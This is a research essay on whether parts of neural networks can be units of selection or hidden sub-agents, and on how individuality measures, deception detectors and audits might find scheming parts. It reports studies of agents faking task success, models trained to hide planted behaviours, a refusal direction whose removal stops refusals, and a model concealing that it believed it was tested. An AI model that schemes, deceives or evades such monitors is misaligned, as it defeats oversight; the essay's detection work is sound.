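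Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection doesn't require a population, only that a system's features vary randomly, that some states last longer than others, and that each state lasts about as long as recent ones did. His example is a single combination lock, which never reproduces and has 23 wheels, each showing a letter. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a particular phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it is right would reduce this to about ten minutes.

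Arthur counts gradient descent as cumulative selection because training on random batches of data makes the weights vary, the changes get smaller as the network improves, and a small step size keeps each state close to the last. He acknowledges that the gradient biases the variation, and compares this to selective breeding. The definition has some odd results. The program that finds the square root of two doesn't count as cumulative selection because it has no random variation, although it improves its guess in the same way. Some units in a trained network are never active, so the gradient for their incoming weights is zero, and without weight decay those weights last forever even though they contribute nothing.

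Even if Arthur is right, the system that undergoes selection is the whole network, and the weights are features of it. His argument doesn't make a subnetwork a unit of selection, just as it doesn't make each wheel of the lock a unit of selection.

### The same equation without a population

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to show that one formula covers natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms. In a population, the change in the average trait due to selection equals the variance of the trait times the slope of relative fitness against it. If the variance is 0.01 and the slope is 2, the average moves by 0.02. In gradient descent, the step size takes the place of the variance, so a step size of 0.01 also moves a single weight by 0.02 if the error falls at a rate of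 2 per unit increase in the weight.

This explains why the two processes can produce similar results, but a step size isn't a set of competing variants. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) shows that if a program makes tiny random changes to one network and accepts or rejects each depending on the error, the network follows the same path as under gradient descent with added noise. So we can't tell from the path the weights took whether there was a population.

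The mathematics also doesn't determine what the population would consist of. *Evolution-Inspired Sample Competition for Deep Neural Network Optimization* (2026) treats the training examples as the individuals and has them compete to influence the network. The units here depend on how the observer chooses to divide the system, as with the circles on the dish of bacteria.

### Training methods that copy

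Ordinary training doesn't copy one part of a network onto another. *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) explains that heredity among circuits in a brain would require circuits that have found a good solution to pass their contents on to circuits that have done worse. In the modular addition network, by contrast, gradient descent doesn't overwrite a weaker circle with a copy of one that works well.

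Some training methods do copy networks, but they usually copy them whole. In population-based training, which researchers at DeepMind introduced in 2017, many networks learn by gradient descent at the same time. Periodically, the program replaces the weights of a poor performer with those of a good one and slightly alters settings such as the step size. The networks vary, pass on their weights and settings, and differ in how many copies they leave, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. *TRON* (2026) evolves networks through repeated rounds of evaluation, reproduction, mutation and survivor selection, and its individuals are also entire networks. In both cases, the program copies a subnetwork only along with the rest of its network, just as an animal's liver is reproduced only along with the rest of the animal.

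*NeuronSoup* (2026) comes closer to selecting parts. Each network in its population can use up to 384 paths through a shared set of neurons, and a network's offspring can combine paths from different parents. A useful path can therefore spread without the rest of its original network, much as a gene can spread through sexual reproduction. Over 10,000 generations, the lowest error fell from 2.43, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. By then the lowest and average errors differed by only 0.0001, which left selection little to act on.

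So part of a neural network can be a unit of selection if the training method copies parts separately. A researcher can look up whether the method does this without computing any individuality score.

### Learning and new levels of individuality

Watson and colleagues draw a different connection between evolution and neural networks in *Design for an Individual*. They want to explain evolutionary transitions in individuality without relying on selection among the larger individuals, which don't exist until the transition is well under way. They find a possible answer in neural networks, where simple local rules for adjusting connections can organise many units into a system that does something no unit does alone. They hypothesise that evolutionary transitions are the equivalent of deep learning, with selection on the existing units adjusting the relationships between them.

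Under the hypothesis, these relationships must make the new whole's behaviour a function of its parts that doesn't break down into separate contributions, as with XOR. Networks need at least one hidden layer to learn such functions.

Watson and colleagues use learning to explain evolution, and they begin with units that already reproduce. In their account, a transition is complete when the parts can replicate only as members of the whole. The hidden units of a neural network never replicated, so they have no ability to replicate independently that they could lose. The account therefore doesn't imply that a group of hidden units becomes a new individual whenever a network learns XOR.

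### Sub-agents that nothing selected

A part could also have goals without ever having been a unit of selection. Kidd (2022) explores this possibility in *Selection processes for subagents*, a set of what he calls rough thoughts about how training might favour networks that contain several agents. The network as a whole does better because of its sub-agents, as an animal does better because of its liver. He suggests five ways this could happen:

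- **Speed.** An animal may have to fight or flee before it knows how strong a predator is. If both plans take time to work out, it helps to have two modules prepare them at once.
- **Simplicity.** Training may find several small circuits with simple goals more easily than one large circuit with a complicated goal.
- **Other agents.** A network that has to predict how a group of people will bargain may do best by simulating each person's choices.
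- **Changing tasks.** If one part of a task changes at a time, it may be cheaper to have a separate module for each part.
- **Criticism.** A module that looks for flaws in the plans of another may improve the result.

The simplicity argument depends heavily on the size of the circuits. Suppose each parameter that a circuit uses must fall within a particular tenth of its range. Four circuits with 5 parameters each then occur together in 1 of every 10²⁰ random networks, while a single circuit with 40 parameters occurs in 1 of every 10⁴⁰. But if the single circuit can reuse the same parts for all four goals and needs only 15 parameters, it occurs in 1 of every 10¹⁵ networks and is easier to find than the four. Kidd lists how many parameters a goal-directed agent needs as an open question.

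The argument about other agents also has a gap, because a chess program can predict that its opponent is trying to win a rook without making the opponent's success its own goal. Simulated people would become sub-agents only if their simulated preferences influenced what the network does, and Kidd does not say when that would happen either.

The argument from speed is easier to test. Kidd proposes training a network on a game in which a crucial fact reaches only its last layer, and checking whether the earlier layers prepare a separate plan for each possibility. Separate plans would show that the network is modular, but not that its modules are agents. If an experimenter reversed the output of the "flee" module, so that the animal ran towards the predator, a module that merely calculates escape routes would go on calculating the same ones. If training continued, gradient descent would probably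 correct the fault, but then the training process would be adapting, not the module. A module in a frozen network could adapt only if its input showed that its earlier plans had failed and it used that information to change them.

Still, if any of Kidd's five processes works as he suggests, a network could contain sub-agents that selection never acted on as units. A search for units of selection alone would miss them.

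### Finding the part to test

Before anyone can test part of a network for goals, they have to identify that part. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network's behaviour has a unique explanation in terms of its parts. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR. Then they removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. Each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logic gates (AND, OR and so on) in an average of 535.8 ways, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

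Starting from an algorithm and searching for it in the network didn't give a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues took just two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and looked for places in the network that behaved like those gates when their activations were changed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

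Many of the 85 circuits probably overlap, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit. The count therefore exaggerates how much the explanations differ. But even choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from such toy networks, but they also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

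He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, asked what a limited number of experiments can establish about a network's parts. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, to determine whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which hidden units carried the answer, they replaced the activations of some units with those from a different sequence, and checked whether the output matched the answer for that sequence at least 90% of the time. Two units were enough in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

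Language models also varied in how many attention heads they needed for the same task. He and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same design on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". All six were at least 98.9% accurate, but GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needed two. In one model, under a stricter threshold, the number rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training. The part an observer identifies at one stage of training may therefore not be the part that performs the task later.

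Behaviour also doesn't always reveal the causal borders that Albantakis and colleagues look for. In an example by He and colleagues, the outputs of a recurrent network and a simple chain depend on their inputs in exactly the same way at a particular delay. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. No number of input–output tests at that delay can tell them apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. If one of four units goes unrecorded, however, networks whose integrated information differs by as much as 1.13 bits can produce identical data.

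With full access, many claims about parts are quite cheap to establish. According to He and colleagues, a test that must eventually confirm a true claim, with at most a probability α of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

ln(1/α) / D*

interventions, where D* is how much evidence each intervention gives against the most similar network for which the claim is false. With α at 5% and D* at 0.01, that is about 300 interventions. The researchers tested 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough" on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 of them.

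These results don't conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues, because if one set of three heads is enough, many others may be too. Ruling out smaller sets took many more interventions, with 100,000 to 300,000 needed to rule out every pair of heads in a model.

He and colleagues also confirmed that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request. In five models, removing it cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding it made the models refuse nearly all harmless requests. Few parts of a network have such a large and well-established effect on behaviour. But the experiments give no sign that this direction acts to keep the refusals going, since they largely stopped when the researchers removed it.

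## What could individuality measures add to the search for scheming sub-agents?

Even a direction that acted to maintain refusals wouldn't be scheming, because people can see a refusal. To show that part of a network is scheming, a researcher must show that the part has a goal, that this goal conflicts with the one developers or users assigned, and that the part deliberately hides the conflict. *SchemeArena* lists similar preconditions for whole agents. An agent must pursue an objective consistently across situations, understand how people monitor it, and work out that scheming would help.

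An individuality score is not direct evidence for any of this. A high score doesn't indicate a goal, as the example of the house regulators shows. It can't indicate a conflict between goals either, because the score doesn't depend on what a state means. Suppose a part stores one bit, and the network reports its results accurately when the bit is on and falsifies them when it is off. If an engineer rewires the network to do the reverse, the bit's A* and Â stay the same, provided the bit itself behaves as before.

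The scores miss concealment for a similar reason. Suppose two clerks each record 10% of coin tosses wrongly, one through carelessness and the other on purpose. If the errors are equally random, each record shares 0.53 bits per toss with the coin. Telling the clerks apart requires evidence of what they knew, such as a private notebook where the dishonest clerk keeps the true results.

### Scheming without a scheming part

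There may also be no separate part to find. *SchemeArena* tested five language-model agents on 400 scenarios, and all five schemed far more often when their instructions included a long-term goal. The models were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the instructions. They may have activated a part that already had the goal, but a simpler explanation is that the models applied their ordinary abilities to a different purpose. Someone who lies uses the same memory and vocabulary as when telling the truth, and we don't assume that a separate part of their brain does the lying.

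If scheming works like this in a network, searching the parts won't find a schemer, however good the measure is. Someone might then mistake the empty result for evidence that the model is safe.

### Zarncke's method inside a network

Zarncke's Unsupervised Agent Discovery is a direct attempt to find agents from a record of states. It works as follows:

1. Filter out variables that show too little activity.
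2. Group the remaining variables into N clusters, using the mutual information between them.
3. Test whether each cluster has a boundary.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and try again.
5. Sort the variables in each cluster into inputs, outputs and internal variables.

The boundary in step 3 is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that carries all the influence between the inside and the outside. The inputs and outputs are supposed to play this role. For someone who knows the present state of the whole cluster, its next internal state should then give almost no information about what happens outside:

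I(inside′; outside′ | inside, inputs, outputs) ≤ ε.

A perfect boundary would have an ε of zero. Zarncke allows a small positive value because every real boundary leaks, and an agent that exchanged nothing with its surroundings couldn't learn or cooperate.

He tried the method on simulated agents that follow simple rules in a shared environment, and he acknowledges that it can't yet discover agents in real-world data. Three failures in the simulations would probably be worse inside a network.

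The first is that agents that interact or share resources quickly end up in one cluster. The parts of a transformer interact constantly through the residual stream, so the boundary test would keep failing and the method would keep reducing the number of clusters until only one was left. The test would then pass trivially, because nothing would be outside the cluster. A sub-agent that had no contact with the rest of the network might stay in a separate cluster, but it couldn't affect what the model does.

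The method also merges devices that do the same thing, like the solar panels. In a network, it could mistake redundant attention heads for a single agent, which would be fairly harmless. Merging would be a more serious mistake if a sub-agent behaved like the compliant parts around it while waiting for an opportunity. The more closely its activity followed theirs, the more likely the method would be to cluster them together.

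Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, show how easily common inputs produce such groups. They trained 12 small networks in three groups of four, with a fixed rule for each group to follow. The networks never communicated, and their rewards didn't depend on one another. The mutual information between their internal states still showed three clear groups when all 12 received the same inputs, but the groups disappeared when each network received its own random inputs.

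This remedy is hard to apply to the parts of a single network, because they all process the same text. A researcher could replace some parts' activations with activations from unrelated texts, but this might put the network into states it never normally reaches.

Zarncke's third problem is that the method misclassifies variables that rarely change, unless the record is long. He changed his simulated agents to avoid such variables, and suggests that a practical version should flag them instead of classifying them. A hidden goal might depend on this kind of variable. Suppose a unit becomes active on one token in a million, when the model encounters a particular opportunity. A record of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of including no cases. Even in an endless record, the unit's entropy is only about 0.00002 bits, so its A* can't be higher than that.

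A sub-agent might also use different units at different times, in which case no fixed set of variables would have a boundary. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) addresses this by letting variables move between the inside, the boundary and the outside over time. But the method is designed to detect macroscopic objects in general, not specifically agents, so it might pick out the vase in Flint's example as readily as the robot.

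### One schemer among 10,000 parts

Suppose, for illustration, that a network has 10,000 candidate parts and exactly one is a schemer. A score flags a schemer 80% of the time and any other part 5% of the time. It will flag about 500 parts that aren't schemers, so the chance that a flagged part is the schemer is 0.8/500.8, or about 0.16%.

This is still 16 times better than picking a part at random. But if checking a part takes a day, checking all the flagged ones takes about two working years, with a 20% chance that the schemer isn't among them. For a flagged part to have an even chance of being the schemer, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.008%.

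These assumptions are generous because they put a schemer in every network. If only one network in 100 contains one, the chance that a flagged part is a schemer falls to about 0.0016%, and the researcher still has about 500 false alarms to check per network. The assumptions also limit the search to 10,000 candidates, which leaves out almost all the ways of dividing up even a small language model. Someone would need another method to draw up that list first.

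Further tests help a lot if their errors are independent. With a second test of the same quality, a part flagged by both has a 2.5% chance of being the schemer, and with a third, a part flagged by all three has a 29% chance. But the schemer has only a 51% chance of being flagged by all three. A* and Â wouldn't be independent tests, because both give high scores to anything with a reliable memory.

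### Looking for content instead

Other methods look for something more like the dishonest clerk's notebook. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on the language model Qwen3-14B tasks it couldn't complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken. The agent could either report the problem or pretend to have succeeded. They trained a detector on the model's activations in 1,500 runs, half of them deceptive, and tested it on another 500.

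The detector used only activations from before the step where the agent's behaviour first revealed the outcome. Its AUROC, the chance that it gives a random deceptive run a higher score than a random honest one, was 89.4%, where guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was 90.4% when the last seven steps before the decision were left out. It averaged 51.2% after the first step of a run, little better than guessing, and 80.0% after ten steps.

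Li and colleagues also shifted the activations of runs that the detector had flagged towards those of honest runs. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest, while 13 of the 48 that would have been honest became deceptive. Overall, this suggests that the detector picks up something that influences the agent's behaviour.

This signal is much closer to evidence of scheming than an individuality score is, though it isn't proof. Li and colleagues labelled the runs by what the agent did, and warn that the signal doesn't directly show an intention to deceive. It also doesn't show a hidden long-term goal, since an agent might fake a result just to finish the task.

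Base rates are a problem here too. Half of the test runs were deceptive, and with the last seven steps left out, the detector classified about 83% of runs correctly. If it did equally well on honest and deceptive runs, and only one run in 1,000 were deceptive, a flagged run would have about a 0.5% chance of being deceptive. A person can read a flagged run and check whether the agent told the truth, but it is much less clear how to check a flagged attention head.

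Audits of models with planted behaviours are a more realistic test, because the investigator doesn't know what to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit this. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

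The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with only an ordinary chat interface. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations did worse. On the group of models where they helped most, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One meant to make models more honest reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

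Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator, who may underuse the tool or fail to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. An individuality score would be especially hard to use, because finding that a group of heads is unusually self-contained doesn't suggest flattery over secret loyalty, or either over a harmless arithmetic module. A direct test would be to give the investigator the scores and see whether its success rate rises above 35.5%.

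Recent work at Anthropic has also moved towards content. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the interpretability team used to concentrate on breaking models into components and describing how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult to reach this way, whereas translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such translations in its monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

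One reason for the change is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This makes it more important to look inside models, but Lindsey wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which an individuality score doesn't show.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do the translation. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These cases are directly relevant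 because an agent's awareness of its situation is one of the preconditions for scheming.

The descriptions can't be trusted without checking, because the training doesn't explicitly reward them for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Still, unlike an A* of 0.53 bits, a description can be right or wrong about what a model believes.

### Choosing where to use expensive tests

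The scores might still help researchers decide which parts to test first. Suppose the intervention test for goals that Kenton and colleagues propose takes 300 trials per part. Testing all 10,000 parts would take 3 million trials, while testing only the 500 or so flagged parts would take about 150,000. The flagged parts would have an 80% chance of including the schemer, compared with 5% for 500 parts chosen at random.

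The saving depends entirely on the made-up detection rates. For the house regulators, researchers following A* would have checked the memory bit first and the adjusting regulator last, or tied for last, which is worse than a random order.

There is better evidence that information measures can find influential parts. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off parts of four language models, starting with the most synergistic, the outputs changed more than when they switched parts off in random order. But researchers can measure influence directly by switching off each part in turn. For the attention heads of GPT-2 small, this takes only 144 interventions, repeated on enough texts. An information score would have to predict goals better than this direct test to be worth computing.

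Riedl and Rosas arrange claims about emergence on a ladder that goes from detection and localisation to causal identification, control and prediction. In the search for scheming sub-agents, an individuality score could at most help with localisation. Researchers would still need experiments to find out what the located part does.

### Watching for changes during training

Researchers could also compute the scores repeatedly during training and look for parts that become more self-contained. A change can be informative even if nobody knows what level is normal. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues have already tracked the synergistic core this way.

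Berg and colleagues show that internal measures can reveal a reorganisation that isn't visible in performance. They trained 12 agents in three groups and rewarded them for making the same choices as others in their group. Partway through, two agents swapped groups. The average reward dipped briefly and then returned to its old level, but the mutual information between the agents' internal states showed the new groups in all five repetitions.

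These measures can also change for reasons unrelated to scheming. A part's A* can rise because its input has become easier to predict, as happened with the copying bit. Researchers could avoid this mistake by using the same texts at every snapshot and keeping the model's replies fixed. But a part may also become more self-contained because it has learned something useful. Riedl and Rosas conjecture that when a network suddenly begins to generalise after a long period of memorising, its information shifts abruptly from redundant to synergistic. If they are right, some of the most striking changes in these measures would reflect ordinary learning.

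The search could also produce many false alarms. Checking 10,000 parts in each of 100 snapshots takes about a million comparisons, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 of them. The method would be more useful for a question chosen in advance, such as whether a particular module becomes more self-contained when developers start training the model on long tasks.

### Testing whether several agents act as one

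The measures seem best suited to groups of AI agents, where the boundaries between the parts are already known. An observer can record each agent's actions separately, and each round of messages provides a natural time step. A group could also pursue something that no member pursues alone, so testing the members one by one might miss it.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports the number-guessing experiments that Riedl and Rosas later discussed. Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. The agents received plain instructions, a personality, or a personality plus an instruction to think about what the others might do.

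The agents couldn't communicate directly, but their shared feedback could make them look coordinated. Riedl therefore compared the results with shuffled records. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time relative to one another, which kept each agent's own pattern but disrupted the coordination between them.

Taken together, the groups showed very strong evidence of synergy in all three conditions. But in a typical group, the present guesses of three agents gave significant information about the group's next error only in the third condition. Riedl concludes that the extra instruction turned a collection of individuals into an integrated, goal-directed unit.

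That may be too strong, because the groups in the third condition weren't significantly more successful overall. Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thinking, and that very simple systems can have it. An experimenter could test whether a group has a goal of its own by replacing one agent with a program that always guesses too high and checking whether the others compensate.

The test is also weak for a single group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 on the main test, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The strong overall result came from combining hundreds of groups, but someone monitoring a real system may have only one. A longer record would help, as long as the agents didn't change how they worked during it.

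Berg and colleagues' method is more promising for identifying which agents belong together. They rewarded agents for matching their group, with a bonus for matching a particular partner. The method found all six pairs of partners in all five repetitions, and its first split kept all three groups intact in four of the five repetitions.

But the method can find teams where there are no agents. In another experiment, Berg and colleagues gave a small language model texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its activations at the four names as if they were four agents. When the texts described two teams, the method recovered the teams in all five repetitions. When the texts put Alice and Bob on one team but described Alice working closely with Carol, it grouped Alice with Bob. The method had detected how the model represented fictional people. A clear division into groups is therefore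 no evidence that the members are agents, or that they are working together.

### Planting a sub-agent

The best way to find out whether an individuality score can detect sub-agents is to build networks that contain one. Nobody seems to have published such a test. *AuditBench* plants behaviours in whole models, and Berg and colleagues plant groups of separate agents. A suitable experiment could go like this:

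1. Build 100 small networks, each with ten modules of the same size and with equally many connections to the rest of the network.
2. In each network, train one module to keep some quantity steady and to adapt if its outputs start having different effects. Train the other nine to store information, copy their input or follow fixed rules.
3. Run an intervention test on every module, and discard any network where the planted agent fails or another module passes.
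4. Have someone who doesn't know which module is the agent rank all ten by their individuality scores.

If the score has nothing to do with goals, it will rank the agent first in about 10 of 100 networks, and in 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time. Ranking the agent first in 20 or more would therefore be good evidence that the score tracks something about agents.

The third step matters because an attempt to plant something can fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used smaller models from *AuditBench* and first checked whether they showed their supposed behaviours. To pass, a model had to show the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 of 13 passed. The method for uncovering hidden behaviours worked on all seven, but including the other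 six could have made it look much worse.

The nine other modules need about as much memory and activity as the agent. Otherwise the score might rank the agent first only because it has more memory. But the match shouldn't be perfect, because if a module without a goal produced exactly the same record as the agent, A* would give them the same score and the experiment would be pointless. Training the modules separately, and matching them only on memory and overall activity, would allow their records to differ in other ways.

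Half of the planted agents should have goals that help with the network's task, and half should have goals that interfere with it. A score that is equally high for both kinds might detect agents but wouldn't distinguish schemers from helpful sub-agents. A second round could hide the boundaries between modules, since a score that works when the modules are given may still fail when they have to be found.

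It may soon be easier to build such modules in language models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a way to train a model so that potentially dangerous knowledge stays in separate modules that developers can switch on or off. A module that contains only knowledge would be a good control. It is an open question whether the same approach could confine a goal to one module. If it couldn't, that would suggest that goals in language models don't belong to separable parts.

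Judging from the house regulators, A* would probably do no better than chance in this experiment. Â is more promising because it can detect a stored target, but modules that only store information would probably score just as high as the planted agents. If some score did succeed, researchers could measure how often it flags the planted agents and the other modules, and use those rates in place of the invented 80% and 5%.
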